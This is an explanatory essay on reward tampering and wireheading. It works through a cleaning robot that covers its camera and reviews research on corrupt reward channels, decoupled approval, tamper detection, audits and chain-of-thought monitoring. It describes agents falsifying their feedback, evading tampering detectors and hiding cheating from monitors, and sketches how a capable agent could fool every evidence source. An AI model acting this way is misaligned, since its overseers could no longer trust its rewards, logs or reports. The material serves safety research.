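*Reward Machines* (2020) describes a more manageable kind. A reward machine has a finite number of internal states, moves between them when certain events happen, and gives rewards that depend on the state it is in. The rule about the cover needs only two states:

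- In the "uncovered" state, a clean picture earns 1. Raising the cover moves the machine to the "covered" state.
- In the "covered" state, every picture earns 0. Removing the cover moves the machine back.

A finite machine can't distinguish all histories. For example, it can't base the robot's reward on the exact number of times the robot has ever covered its camera, because it can't keep an unlimited count. The machine also depends on something else to detect that the camera has been covered. If it stores its current state where the robot can write, the robot can change that state back to "uncovered". The owner can prevent this by recalculating the state from the log.

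In *Online Learning of Non-Markovian Reward Models*, an agent learns such a machine for itself by running experiments to find out which sequences of events earn reward. It acts on its current hypothesis until something contradicts it. This could save the designers of a hard task a lot of work, but it seems unlikely to help against wireheading, because the agent's experiments may reveal a trick that the designers' rule doesn't cover.

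A history-based reward function doesn't protect itself from tampering either. Everitt and colleagues point out that the original function can't "punish" the agent once a new one is in place. The log would show the robot's edit to its program, but the edited program would no longer deduct anything for it. They therefore suggest combining history-based rewards with designs that remove the motive for reward-function tampering, such as current-RF optimisation.

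### Hibbard's backward-looking agent

*Self-Modeling Agents and Reward Generator Corruption* (Hibbard, 2015) describes an agent that learns which actions are valuable from the record of its own history, and gives a value of 0 to past actions that made people easier to please.

AIXI values an action by looking ahead, which can take an impossible amount of computing. Hibbard's agent looks back instead. For each past step i, it adds up the discounted utility of what actually followed, up to the present step t:

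value of step i = (uᵢ + γuᵢ₊₁ + γ²uᵢ₊₂ + … + γᵗ⁻ⁱuₜ) / (1 − γᵗ⁻ⁱ⁺¹)

The division makes short and long stretches of history comparable. Suppose γ is 0.9 and the three steps from i onwards have utilities 1, 0 and 1. Their discounted sum is 1 + 0 + 0.81 = 1.81. Dividing this by 1 − 0.729 = 0.271 gives about 6.7, compared with 10 for a floor that is always clean. The agent adds these values to its history as if they were observations. It then looks for the most probable program that explains the whole record, favouring short programs, and uses it to predict the value of each possible next action.

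Past rewards didn't affect the robot's choice, but here the agent needs past utilities to estimate what its next action is worth. Those utilities still don't count towards what the agent can gain.

To stop the agent from corrupting the people it serves, Hibbard bases its utilities on people's values. The agent uses its model of the world to simulate people at a particular time and has them evaluate a history. If it simulates people as they were just before each action, it can keep up with their values as they change, but Hibbard says this also gives it an incentive to change them. If it uses people at one common time to evaluate every action, it learns no connection between its actions and changes in the people evaluating them. But the common time has to move forward as the agent runs, and the agent may have an incentive to rewrite itself to keep that time fixed.

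Hibbard chooses the people just before each action and adds a test. Let δ(n) be the value that people at a later time n place on what followed the action, minus the value that people just before the action place on the same events. Since the events are the same, a positive δ(n) means that people have become easier to please. He offers three possible conditions for an action to pass:

- **Condition 1:** δ(n) is never above 0.
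- **Condition 2:** the sum of all the δ(n) is not above 0.
- **Condition 3:** the sum is not above 0 when the first δ(n) counts once, the next counts twice, and so on. This amounts to fitting a straight line that starts at zero just before the action and requiring that it doesn't slope upwards.

An action that fails the chosen condition gets a value of 0. The conditions can disagree, as they do for these three sets of changes in an owner's judgments:

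| δ at three later times | Condition 1 | Condition 2 | Condition 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, −1, −1 | Pass | Pass (sum −2) | Pass (weighted sum −5) |
| +3, 0, −1 | Fail | Fail (sum 2) | Pass (weighted sum 0) |
| −3, 0, +2 | Fail | Pass (sum −1) | Fail (weighted sum 3) |

Condition 3 allows flattery whose effect wears off, but not influence that grows. Condition 1 is the strictest, but it could penalise a lot of harmless behaviour. If the robot truthfully explains why it cleans behind the fridge and the owner comes to value that work more, δ is positive. It is also positive if she becomes more easygoing for unrelated reasons. The test measures how her judgments changed after the action, but not whether the robot changed them or did so honestly.

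An unalterable log would support Hibbard's design, which takes the agent's history as given. Without one, an embedded agent that could delete the entry in which it flattered its owner might also delete the 0 it got for doing so. But the log isn't enough, because the agent never gets a 0 for an action it hasn't tried. It has to infer from the manipulations in its record that a new kind of manipulation would also be worth nothing. If all its zeros come from flattery, it may or may not expect a 0 for a threat.

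Hibbard accepts this limitation. He writes that whether the zeros prevent similar actions in future depends on how accurately the agent's model generalises from past to future, and he finds it hard to imagine a proof that it will do so accurately. He thinks it may be possible to estimate the probability instead, and that safety may in practice have to rest on statistical confidence. That standard is reasonable for most engineering, but it is weakest for rare and novel actions, which the record covers least.

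### What a perfect log can't tell the agent

An accurate log doesn't by itself settle whether reward follows the floor or the picture. After reading a log L, the robot's odds on these two hypotheses are

P(floor | L) / P(picture | L) = [P(floor) / P(picture)] × [P(L | floor) / P(L | picture)]

If the picture has always matched the floor, the last fraction is 1 and the odds don't change. A robot that began with odds of 1,000 to 1 in favour of the floor still has those odds after a million such entries. Protecting the entries from alteration doesn't change the odds either, because the entries' accuracy was never in doubt.

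Only an entry in which the floor and the picture differ can change the odds. Suppose the brush meets grit while the picture looks clean, and the reward is 1. If that reward has a probability of 1 in 100 under the floor hypothesis and is certain under the picture hypothesis, the odds fall to 10 to 1 in favour of the floor. After a second such entry, they are 10 to 1 in favour of the picture. A robot that learns from an accurate log therefore tends to conclude, correctly, that its reward follows the signal. Cohen and colleagues' experiment with the sheet of paper can only give the same result.

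Everitt and Hutter argue that an agent that treats reward as evidence of what people want has essentially no chance of learning which situations are good and which only appear good because something has corrupted the data, if all its data are reward numbers. Both kinds of situation can produce the same numbers. A log can guarantee that a recorded reward hasn't changed, but the agent needs another kind of entry to find out, for example, whether the floor it was rewarded for cleaning was clean.

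## When the log faithfully records false evidence

If the cleaning robot covers its camera on Wednesday, a tamper-resistant log preserves a picture of a spotless floor, and every later check confirms that nobody has changed the picture.

The entry is authentic but false. A log's guarantees begin when the logger receives something, and the robot acted before that.

### How a false entry gets into a sound log

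Evidence about the floor can go wrong in three places before it reaches the log. The sensor can give a false reading, as the covered camera does. The person who judges the work can be mistaken or come to want something easier. The message can also change in transit, as when the owner enters a 2 on her phone and the logging unit receives a 9.

Cryptography helps only when a message is changed after it is sent. If the phone signs each score as the owner enters it, anyone can later check that the phone sent a 2. A camera could also sign its pictures to protect them on the way to the disk. But signatures don't help if the evidence is already false when it is signed. A covered camera would sign pictures of its cover, and the phone would sign generous scores from an owner whom the robot has worn down.

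*REALab* (Kumar, Uesato and colleagues, 2020) describes a simulated world in which an agent can interfere with the feedback it learns from. Meters measure what is happening, a feedback provider stands in for the supervisor, and registers carry the feedback to the agent. A register is a physical object in the simulation, typically a pair of blocks whose distance apart encodes a number, so an agent that pushes a block changes its own feedback. Moving one block falsifies only the next reading, while moving the other falsifies every later one. The lasting fault can also represent a supervisor whose preferences have changed, since the agent receives the same numbers either way. The two cases differ for a supervisor reading a log, because she can test the equipment that carries her feedback but may not notice that her own standards have slipped.

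Kumar and colleagues give the example of an automated assistant that gets its user addicted to games, which makes the user's preferences easier to predict and satisfy. In another example, an AI runs a trading firm and subtly alters the program that calculates net profit. The owners could expose this by selling everything, and might find that assets they had valued at $1 million fetch only $10. But selling everything is expensive, so they rarely do it, and the firm loses a lot of money before they find out. A log of the daily profit figures would be complete and in the correct order, but the figures themselves would be wrong.

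### Rewards that may be corrupt

Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues (2017), in *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel*, put the problem in mathematical form. Their corrupt-reward decision process has six parts: the states S, the actions A, the possible rewards (numbers from 0 to 1), the transition probabilities T, the true reward function Ṙ and a corruption function C. The first five make up an ordinary decision process. The corruption function describes what happens to the reward before the agent observes it, which can differ from state to state:

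R̂(s) = C_s(Ṙ(s))

Ṙ(s) is the true reward in state s, and R̂(s) is the reward the agent observes there. "Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel" gives the example of a house robot that discovers that standing in the shower short-circuits its reward sensor. The corruption function C turns every reward into 1 in the shower and may leave the reward unchanged in other rooms. The agent sees only R̂, so a log of its rewards contains only R̂.

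An agent's regret is how much less true reward it collects than it could have collected by knowing from the start which process it was in. If M is the set of processes the agent might face, and M includes every possible true reward function and every possible corruption function, then for any policy π

Reg(M, π) ≥ ½ × max Reg(M, π′)

where Reg is the regret in the worst case and the maximum is over all policies π′. In other words, no agent can guarantee a worst case less than half as bad as that of the worst agent possible. Everitt and colleagues call this a no-free-lunch theorem.

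The proof pairs each world with a mirror image. Suppose the robot has 100 steps to divide between cleaning and sitting with its camera covered, and it observes a reward of 1 at every step either way. In one world, cleaning is truly worth 1 and sitting covered is worth 0, so the cover corrupts the reward. In the mirror world, these values are swapped, so the reward for cleaning is the corrupt one. Both worlds produce the same observations. A robot that cleans for 70 steps earns a true reward of 70 in the first world and 30 in the second, so its regret could be as high as 70. Dividing its time equally lowers the worst case to 50, the lowest possible, while choosing one activity for all 100 steps risks a regret of 100.

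The mirror world is absurd because nobody wants a robot that covers its own camera. But the robot can rule that world out only if it starts with some assumption about how rewards go wrong, and it can't learn that assumption from a longer or better protected record of R̂.

Everitt and colleagues therefore also assume that the designers can guarantee that certain states are safe, such as those in which the agent is back in the laboratory, and that at most q of the other, risky states are corrupt. They assume an easy environment too, in which the agent can reach any state, can stay in any state and has plenty of good states available. For instance, at least half the risky states have a true reward of ½ or more.

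Even then, an agent that maximises observed reward can do almost as badly as possible. With n risky states, its regret per step can approach 1 − 1/n, which is 0.9 for ten states. Regret can be just as high for an agent that tries to maximise true reward and treats observed reward only as evidence of it. After visiting every state, this agent still has to choose the one that is probably best, and its choice may be the corrupt one. Value reinforcement learning, which also uses reward as evidence, needed an extra assumption to avoid this problem.

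### How one state can expose another

The difficulty is that an ordinary reinforcement learner learns what a state is worth only by being in that state, so all its evidence about a corrupt state comes from the corrupt state itself. Everitt and colleagues propose decoupled reinforcement learning, in which an agent in state s may receive a report R̂ₛ(s′) about the reward of another state s′.

Suppose the owner displays her scores for three situations on a screen, and the robot reads the screen through its camera. When the camera is covered, the robot reads whatever is printed on the cover.

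| Situation in which the robot reads the scores | Score for a swept kitchen | Score for a muddy hall | Score for a covered camera |
|---|---|---|---|
| Swept kitchen | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Muddy hall | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Covered camera | 0 | 0 | 1 |

If at most one of the three situations gives false reports, the bottom row can't be true, because both of the others would then be false. The true scores must therefore be 1, 0 and 0, so the robot can conclude that the covered camera is the corrupt state.

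An ordinary reinforcement learner would receive only the scores on the diagonal of this table, which are 1, 0 and 1. At most one of those scores is false, but it could be any of them, so four sets of true scores remain possible. Nothing in the learner's experience suggests that covering the camera is worse than sweeping the kitchen.

In general, an agent can learn every state's true reward in finite expected time if each state is observable either from a safe state or from more than 2q states, where q is the maximum number of corrupt states. In the second case, correct reports always outnumber false ones. If one state may be corrupt, three reports are enough, but two might disagree, and the agent couldn't tell which was correct. If two states may be corrupt, the agent needs five reports.

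A tamper-resistant log is useful here because the robot can't be in the kitchen, in the hall and behind the cover at once. It has to collect the rows of the table at different times, and comparing them depends on Monday's row still being intact on Wednesday. A robot that could rewrite its record could make the first two rows agree with the third. The log preserves the contradiction, provided that the conflicting observations were recorded.

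Some kinds of feedback provide evidence about more states than others. An agent that watches a person act learns mainly about the states that person could soon reach. Everitt and colleagues construct a case in which such an agent misperceives its supervisor in one of two states, gets no useful evidence from the other and settles permanently in the wrong one. Stories can describe almost any situation, and an agent can hear them almost anywhere. Careful human evaluations can also cover any situation, and people can give them in the laboratory. Everitt and colleagues expect stories and evaluations to work under reasonably realistic assumptions, and suggest that an agent with several kinds of feedback would be the safest.

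The limit on the number of corrupt states is essential because if every state were corrupt in a consistent way, the reports would agree with one another just as they would if all of them were true. The model also treats C as fixed, which fits a faulty shower better than an agent that deliberately corrupts its reward. Everitt and colleagues left open what happens if the agent's actions can change C, as they would if it built a delusion box, or if the agent receives false information about which state it is in.

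Later work has relaxed some of these assumptions for Q-learning, a standard method that estimates the value of each action in each state. *Corruption-Tolerant Asynchronous Q-Learning with Near-Optimal Rates* (2025) lets an adversary replace a portion of the rewards with arbitrary values, and *Robust Asynchronous Q-Learning under Reward and State Corruption via Batching* (2026) also lets it distort the next state that the learner observes. Both give guarantees for the learner, but neither describes a wireheading agent. A separate policy collects the data, and in the 2025 paper rewards are corrupted at random, so false rewards are scattered among true ones in every state. When the robot covers its camera, however, every reward it receives is false, and it covers the camera to get those false rewards.

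### Choosing at random among good options

If an agent can't cross-check its rewards, it can still limit the damage by maximising them less strictly. Everitt and colleagues study a quantilising agent, which visits every state, lists those with an observed reward of at least some threshold δ, picks one of them at random and stays there. In an easy environment with |S| states, of which at most q are corrupt, they set δ at 1 − √(q/|S|). The regret per step is then at most

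1 − (1 − √(q/|S|))²

If one state in a thousand is corrupt, this comes to about 0.06, compared with nearly 1 for the agents that pick the best-looking state.

They tested the idea in a small grid with one corrupt tile, which had an observed reward of 1 and a true reward of 0, and one, two or four goal tiles, each with a true reward of 0.9. After a million steps, averaged over 100 runs, Q-learning had an observed reward of about 0.92 per step but a true reward of 0.03 or less. A quantilising agent with δ at 0.8 had a true reward of only 0.05 with one goal tile, but 0.50 with two and 0.77 with four. Individual runs varied widely because the agent commits to one random choice, which is sometimes the corrupt tile.

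Randomness helps only if the agent chooses at random among different sources of reward. For the robot, covering the lens with cloth, tape or paint should count as one option. If many actions lead to the same corrupt state, an agent that picks actions at random will often end up there. A version of Q-learning that picks actions partly at random never had an average true reward above about 0.11.

Suppose the robot chooses at random among 19 acceptable ways of cleaning and one way of covering the camera. The risk that it covers the camera is 1 in 20 if it chooses once, but rises to 64% over 20 days if it chooses again every morning, and a permanent cover would block the camera from then on. The method therefore seems better suited to choosing a policy than to choosing daily plans.

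### Feedback on an action the agent did not take

Decoupling can also be part of how an agent learns. *Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval* (Uesato, Kumar and colleagues, 2020) starts from a supervisor who scores actions by their overall consequences, so the agent only needs to find the action with the highest approval at each step and has no reason to plan ahead. In the simplest arrangement, the agent describes an action and the supervisor scores it before the agent acts, so an action that tampers with the scoring can't raise its own score.

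That would require a person to wait beside the agent at every step. Decoupled approval has a similar effect without the wait. The agent draws two actions independently from the same policy, carries out one and asks for feedback on the other. It learns only from that feedback.

For example, suppose the robot can either push a block, which adds 10 to the next score it receives, or sweep, and it currently does each half the time. The owner gives sweeping 1 and pushing 0. If the robot asks about the action it has just taken, sweeping earns 1 and pushing earns 0 + 10 = 10, so training favours pushing. If it asks about an independently chosen action, the extra 10 arrives half the time, whichever action it asks about. Sweeping then averages 1 + 5 = 6 and pushing 0 + 5 = 5, so sweeping leads by 1, as it does in the owner's scores.

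In the policy-gradient formula, k is the action in the question, d is the owner's score for it and c is whatever the tampering adds:

Δθ = α × (d + c) × ∇ log π(k | s)

Because c doesn't depend on k, its effects on each action's probability cancel on average, so the expected adjustment is the same as without tampering.

The proof fails if tampering raises only the scores for tampering. Suppose pushing the block adds 10 to answers about pushing and nothing to answers about sweeping, and the robot pushes with probability p. The average score is then 10p for pushing and still 1 for sweeping, so training favours pushing once p exceeds 0.1. Uesato and colleagues suspect that their method still works if such actions are rare enough. This example supports that, but they leave a rigorous treatment to later work.

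They tested it in REALab, in a task where an agent collects small apples worth 1 each and then unlocks a door to reach a large one worth 10. They counted an episode as tampering if the feedback the agent observed ever differed from the true feedback by more than 10.

| Agent | Episodes with tampering | Average true return |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 78% | 1.0 |
| The same, with a penalty from a tampering detector | 84% | 1.2 |
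| Approval, Q-learning | 26% | 9.5 |
| Decoupled approval, Q-learning | 12% | 11.9 |
| Approval, policy gradient | 18% | 13.4 |
| Decoupled approval, policy gradient | 6% | 13.7 |
| Trained on true rewards that it could not touch | 6% | 14.8 |

The agent in the last row gained nothing by tampering, so 6% is roughly the rate at which agents disturb the blocks by accident. Approval without decoupling accounts for most of the improvement. Agents trained that way gathered apples as intended and moved the blocks only when they came across them by chance.

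The tampering detector caught every episode of tampering by an agent trained without it. But when Uesato and colleagues trained an agent against the detector, the agent learned to shift both blocks a little at a time and tampered undetected in 46% of episodes. A detector that works on one agent's records may therefore fail once its verdicts become part of another agent's reward.

The results come from two training runs per agent, each of about 100 million steps. The approval came from a network that had already learned the task from true rewards, so the experiment assumed a supervisor with sound judgement and tested interference with the channel. The setting also made tampering easy to avoid. Kumar and colleagues report that agents could finish their tasks without noticing the blocks, and that when the blocks were too far from the apples, agents never learned that tampering was possible.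 They say a design that tampers in REALab needs more work, but one that passes may still tamper in the real world. The agents that studied their scorer in July 2026 did so without anyone placing it in their path.

### When every measurement agrees

Cross-checking exposes a false measurement by finding that it disagrees with others. *Benchmarks for Detecting Measurement Tampering* (Roger, Greenblatt and colleagues, 2023) studies the case in which an AI system falsifies all the measurements so that they agree.

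In one of their four datasets, short programs begin with a diamond in a vault. A "protector" and a "robber" then run commands, and three measurements follow: the greatest shine in the vault, the greatest hardness, and whether the vault's printed description includes the word "Diamond". In one program, the robber takes the diamond but leaves a rock that is just as hard, and the protector has already rewritten the shine reading and the printed description. All three measurements therefore indicate that a diamond is in the vault when it is gone.

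A detector has to distinguish these fake positives from real ones. It trains on a trusted set of examples, where the commands are simple enough that the measurements always match the truth. It also trains on an untrusted set, where 40% of the examples are real positives and 10% are fake ones, without labels to tell them apart. The detector starts from a language model that can already predict the measurements, including the false ones. Researchers hope that a model must represent how the falsification works to predict false readings correctly, and that they can extract this knowledge. Roger and colleagues score a detector by how often it ranks a real positive above a fake one. Their methods beat simple baselines on most of the datasets but fell short of the best possible performance.

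The researchers wrote the discrepancies by hand, so none of the examples came from an AI that was trying to avoid detection. The trusted set is still a useful idea for a log. Entries from a period when people understood everything the agent was doing give a detector reliable examples to learn from, but only if the agent can't edit them later.

More recent evidence suggests that models can misuse even a perfect cross-check. In *Easy to Catch a Liar, Hard to Clear an Honest One*, Nik Khah (2026) gave language models a game with two buttons, exactly one of which paid a point in each round. After four rounds, the payouts might swap, the scorekeeper might start reporting the opposite of every result, or both. Either change alone produced the same reports, as in the proof of the no-free-lunch theorem. Each prompt also contained one verified record, which gave the true result of a round beside the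 scorekeeper's report. Because a lying scorekeeper reversed every result after the fourth round, this one record was enough to determine whether the scorekeeper was lying.

The larger models almost always recognised a lying scorekeeper. But the 72-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 also called an honest scorekeeper a liar 38% of the time when nothing had changed, and 58% of the time when the payouts had swapped. The 38% figure is more reliable, because in those cases the model was always right when the prompt stated the answer. The Qwen models also did worse when the record concerned round 6 instead of round 5, and a Llama model did worse when a different letter stood for "honest", although neither change should matter.

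Even when the two large Qwen models had correctly answered that the scorekeeper was reporting the opposite of every result, they treated its reports about a new pair of buttons as true more than 80% of the time. These were older models that had to answer with a single letter, without written reasoning, so a current model that can reason first might do much better. The experiment still shows that a model given decisive evidence won't necessarily use it.

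### What the log would have to contain

To help against a covered camera, a log needs entries from several sources that no single trick can fool all at once. The robot's log might combine its camera with a grit sensor in the brush, the weight of the dustbin and photographs that a neighbour takes at random times. Each source should sign its own readings and send them promptly to a witness the robot can't reach. Arms inspectors have a similar problem when a host country might have altered their radiation detectors. *Inter-detector differential fuzz testing for tamper detection in gamma spectrometers* (2026) describes running one detector at many random settings to obtain a signature that can reveal tampering with another detector of the same type. The random settings presumably make a forgery harder to prepare, but manufacturing differences and wear can also cause discrepancies between detectors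 that nobody has tampered with.

Several copies of the same source add little. Suppose the robot has five sensors and each gives a false reading one time in ten. If their faults are independent, at least three are wrong together a little under 1% of the time. But if they all point at the same patch of floor, one clean patch can make all five readings misleading. The 1% figure also covers only accidental faults, and an agent whose reward depends on a majority of the sensors has a reason to look for whatever makes three of them give false readings at once.

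The entries should also date from before the agent could influence them, which is easier to arrange for standards than for facts. If the owner scores a thousand photographs before she first switches the robot on, the robot can't have influenced the scores, and a log can preserve them as a fixed record of what she means by "clean". But the scores don't show whether the kitchen was clean on Wednesday, and no evidence about that can exist before Wednesday. Similarly, Kumar and colleagues argue that an agent that learns only from data collected before it acts has few or no opportunities to tamper, but they expect realistic systems to alternate between collecting data, learning and acting, which brings the opportunities back.

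Approving actions in advance avoids part of this difficulty. If the log records the robot's proposed action, then the owner's score, then the action, the robot can't use the action to improve the score, and any mismatch between the proposal and the action is visible afterwards. But the score depends on how well the owner can foresee the action's effects, and she may approve "adjust lens housing" because it sounds harmless.

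A sufficiently capable agent could still corrupt all of these sources. It might not need to touch the sensors, because it could change what they measure by sweeping the dirt under a rug and putting some of it in the dustbin to make up the weight. It could learn when the neighbour usually visits, or befriend her. It could behave well while the owner was choosing which sources to trust, so that she dropped the ones that seemed redundant. If an earlier version of the agent had helped to collect the trusted examples, it might have influenced even those. Once every source gives the same false answer, the log of a dirty house would match the log of a clean one entry for entry. Everitt and colleagues showed that corruption of this kind is undetectable without further assumptions.

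## Using logs to detect, deter and correct tampering

Few agents will manage to falsify every source of evidence at once. A cleaning robot that hangs a cloth over its camera leaves other traces in its log, such as the motor commands that lifted the cloth and a dustbin weight that stops rising. A reward program that scores only the camera images will still give full reward, but someone who reads the whole log may question why the robot has stopped collecting dirt.

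### Keeping the audit separate from the reward

A record that is a poor source of reward can therefore still be good evidence for an overseer, human or program. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a handbook on training language models by reinforcement learning, argues for auditing behaviour separately from scoring it. When a model exploits its reward function, the reward goes up, so nobody can detect the exploit from the reward. The log can reveal it, for example by showing that an agent searches repeatedly but never uses what it finds. An audit can also explain why an agent failed, and people can search old logs to answer questions they hadn't thought of at the time. If the owner hears that robots of this model cover their cameras, she can check her own robot's logs back to the day she bought it.

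She can only search for what the robot recorded. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* recommends that developers log an agent's inputs, tool calls, outputs, outcomes and reasoning, including the plans it rejected. It leaves the companies that deploy the agent responsible for protecting the log and setting up alerts based on it.

A reward maximiser has no reason to behave differently unless an audit's findings affect what it maximises. Using an audit as a deterrent therefore makes it less separate from the agent's objective.

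### How likely discovery has to be

Suppose the owner discovers tampering with probability p and then cancels all the robot's reward for the period. With n steps left, covering the camera is worth (1 − p)(n − 3) on average and cleaning is still worth 0.6n. Covering pays only while

(1 − p)(n − 3) > 0.6n

which means while p is below (0.4n − 3)/(n − 3). With 20 steps left, the threshold is 5/17, or about 0.29. With 100 left it is about 0.38, and it approaches 0.4 as the horizon grows, because the three lost steps stop mattering and the robot is just comparing 1 with 0.6.

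The owner can miss most of the tampering and still deter it, but only because honest work already earns a fairly high reward. If the house were so dirty that cleaning earned 0.1 per step, the robot would have 2 to lose instead of 12, and she would have to catch it 88% of the time. If the task were impossible, honest work would earn nothing, and anything less than certain detection would fail to deter tampering. Many of the agents that attacked Hugging Face in July 2026 had impossible tasks.

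Wrongful accusations also weaken deterrence. If the owner cancels an honest robot's reward one time in ten, cleaning is worth only 10.8 to the robot, and she has to catch about 36% of real tampering to deter it, instead of 29%.

The robot either covers its camera or doesn't, but many agents can choose how much to cheat. *Reward Hacking Challenges Oversight of Autonomous Research Agents* (2026) models an agent that picks the reward r it will get by cheating so as to maximise

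r − λφ(r)

where φ(r) is how detectable a cheat of that size is and λ is how much pressure detection puts on the agent. It cheats only if the best available value is higher than the reward for honest work. For example, let φ(r) be r² and let honest work earn 0.3. When λ is 0.5, the agent cheats its way to a reward of 1, which is worth 0.5 after the risk. When λ is 0.8, it settles for a reward of about 0.63 and still does slightly better than by honest work. Only when λ reaches about 0.83 does honesty become the better choice. Moderate pressure therefore makes cheating smaller and harder to notice before it stops it, as if the robot left a few dirty pictures in for realism.

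The model also implies that an audit deters only the cheating it can detect. For example, retesting an agent's work on fresh data does not deter a cheat that works just as well on fresh data. Logging the robot's motor commands makes it more likely to be caught using a cloth, but may not deter it from sweeping dirt under the rug.

All these calculations depend on three assumptions, any of which can be false: that the agent weighs the penalty, that it expects someone to read the log, and that it can't block the response.

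An agent may not weigh a later penalty at all. A guest on AXRP (2025), an AI safety podcast, described a training method in which later rewards don't reinforce earlier actions. An agent trained this way has no incentive to spend three steps on a cover that brings reward only afterwards. By the same logic, a deduction next week would not discourage tampering that brings immediate reward. Agents trained in the ordinary way can respond to penalties, as Metoyer's did when each press of their reset carried a penalty of 0.1, but that penalty was certain and immediate.

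*Incentive-Responsive Agents* (Su, 2026) adapts the economics of employment to AI agents that work for one person over a long period. Su proves that an incentive has no effect unless it enters the agent's decisions, which rules out many of the incentives people write into prompts. In 240 runs with two language models, prompts that talked about incentives had no detectable effect on how often the models succeeded. In a simulation, a full system of verification, pay and continued employment cut the rate of gaming from 0.333 to 0.115. Su programmed the simulated agents to respond to incentives, so this result shows how the system would affect agents that respond to pay, but doesn't show that current models do.

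A log deters an agent to the extent that the agent expects to be caught, so a log that nobody reads might still work for a while. But expecting the log to be read can also give the agent a reason to tamper with it. The agents in July expected a scorer to read their records, and some tried to falsify them.

If the robot can block the response, as it could by jamming the door first, it makes no difference how carefully the owner reads.

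### Paying after the audit

A robot that discounts future rewards can gain from tampering even when it is certain to be detected. Suppose each step of delay reduces a reward's weight by 1%. With 20 steps left, covering the camera is worth about 15.2 and cleaning about 10.9. If an audit 200 steps after the end of the job deducts 17 points, the deduction lowers the value of covering by only about 1.9 when the robot decides. Covering is still worth 13.4, more than cleaning, so the robot covers the camera.

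The owner can fix this by withholding all the reward until the audit is over. Both plans then yield their reward at the same time, so discounting shrinks both rewards by the same factor and the threshold returns to 5/17. She can also wait for better evidence, such as a visitor's complaint about the floor. But the robot then gets one reward for the whole job instead of one per step, which makes it much harder to learn which actions were good.

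*Occamy-1.0* (2026) describes a related precaution for a language model that does office work. The developers add the grading material only after they have sealed the agent's process, so the agent can't read or edit the material while it works. They also audit complete records of its runs. In 4,352 runs they confirmed four cases of reward hacking, all on the same task, which they attribute more to faults in the task than to any strategy of the model's. The true number may be higher, because they confirm a case only when they can link a specific action to manipulation of the grading.

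The delay could be much longer. In *Controlling the options AIs can pursue*, Carlsmith suggests that people who can't yet tell what an AI wants could commit to examining its motivations later, with better tools, and rewarding it then. This would work only if the AI cared about rewards that far off and trusted people to keep the promise.

Withholding reward means the robot no longer benefits from fooling the reward program for an afternoon, but the whole reward then depends on what the auditor concludes. The robot may still get its 17 points by persuading her that the cloth fell over the lens by accident, or by being so pleasant all week that she only skims the log.

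### Correcting rewards already paid

If the owner finds Wednesday's cloth on Sunday, she can run a corrected reward function over the logged pictures and commands. If that function gives no reward for pictures taken while the cover is on, Wednesday's 17 rewards of 1 become 0. Because the log is append-only, she adds the new rewards as later entries that refer to the old ones. A reader can then see both what the robot received and what it should have received.

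This matters most for training, where the false rewards would encourage the robot to cover the camera and the corrected ones would discourage it. But if engineers have already trained the robot on Wednesday's entries, correcting the log doesn't change its network. They would have to go back to a copy saved before Wednesday and train it again, or keep training the current network and hope that the habit fades. The correction also can't recover what the floor looked like under the cloth, so the owner has to decide whether an unseen floor earns 0, earns the usual average or doesn't count either way.

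Recomputing past rewards also gives the robot a reason to hide its tampering. Without recomputation, past rewards don't affect its decisions because nothing it does can change them. Once an audit can revise them, the robot can benefit from protecting them. Suppose it has collected 48 points with its camera covered and expects a 30% chance that the owner will cancel them. If it spends five steps hiding the cloth and distracting her, it would give up about 3 points from cleaning but avoid an expected loss of 14.4 points.

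An honest robot has a milder version of this motive. If it has earned 48 points fairly but faces a 10% risk of a wrongful cancellation, it would lose 4.8 points on average. Removing that risk would be worth up to eight steps of cleaning. Moving the decision from a reward program to an auditor therefore moves the incentive too, as Clark's argument about people who can overrule an agent would predict. This may still be an improvement, because an auditor can ask questions and change her methods, but she also has weaknesses that a program doesn't.

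### Honesty or concealment

Developers often apply penalties during training instead of announcing them to an agent that plans with them in mind. A detector reads the record, flagged behaviour receives less reward, and the training program adjusts the network. This discourages getting flagged, which an agent can avoid either by not tampering or by tampering in ways the detector misses, and the penalty alone doesn't distinguish the two.

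OpenAI's *Detecting misbehavior in frontier reasoning models* (2025) reports both effects. OpenAI used one language model to monitor the chain of thought, or written reasoning, of another model during training on programming tasks. The monitor was good at spotting cheating, and much better when it could read the reasoning as well as the actions. When OpenAI penalised reasoning that the monitor flagged, the model cheated less often, but the monitor missed almost all of the remaining cheating. In that experiment the monitor could read only the reasoning, so an auditor with a full log might have caught more. OpenAI still advised developers against putting strong pressure on a model's reasoning.

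Later results are more mixed. Taufeeque, Heimersheim and colleagues (2026), in *The Obfuscation Atlas*, penalised models using detectors that read their internal activity. Some models stayed honest and others learned to evade the detector. Models could stay honest when the penalty was large enough and training also kept them close to their original behaviour. *Mitigating Reward Hacking with RL Training Interventions* reports that, for one small model, the best interventions prevented a significant increase in reward hacking without harming task performance. It also warns about imperfect monitors and large differences between training runs. So penalties can teach honesty, but it is hard to tell from the detector's own figures whether they have done so in a particular case. Uesato's agents, for example, would have looked honest by that measure because they learned to tamper without setting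 off their detector.

Forbidding reward hacking can also backfire. The Decoder reports an Anthropic experiment in which models warned against reward hacking showed the most misalignment and models permitted to do it showed the least. The experiment tested instructions rather than penalties, but it's a reason for caution about using a log mainly to catch an agent breaking rules.

*Reporting Tasks as Reward-Hackable* proposes having models report the loopholes they find in training, so that honesty is their best policy. Its author describes the idea as untested. If a robot faced no risk of discovery, it would need a bonus of more than 5 points to report the loose cloth and clean rather than use the cloth. That bonus might also give it a reason to leave cloths lying about.

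An audit of a model's reasoning seems to work best when nobody trains on its results, so developers need to keep auditing and training separate, but they sometimes fail to by accident. OpenAI found that in some of its training runs, the programs that scored its models could read the models' reasoning. It said its analyses showed no clear reduction in how well people could monitor the models, though it couldn't rule out effects that are harder to measure. Redwood Research's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”* mostly agrees, but adds that even if reading the reasoning changed the scores too little for OpenAI to measure, the effect could add up over so much training. A model might, for example, stop mentioning a bad goal that it had rarely mentioned before. The review considers this possible but unlikely.

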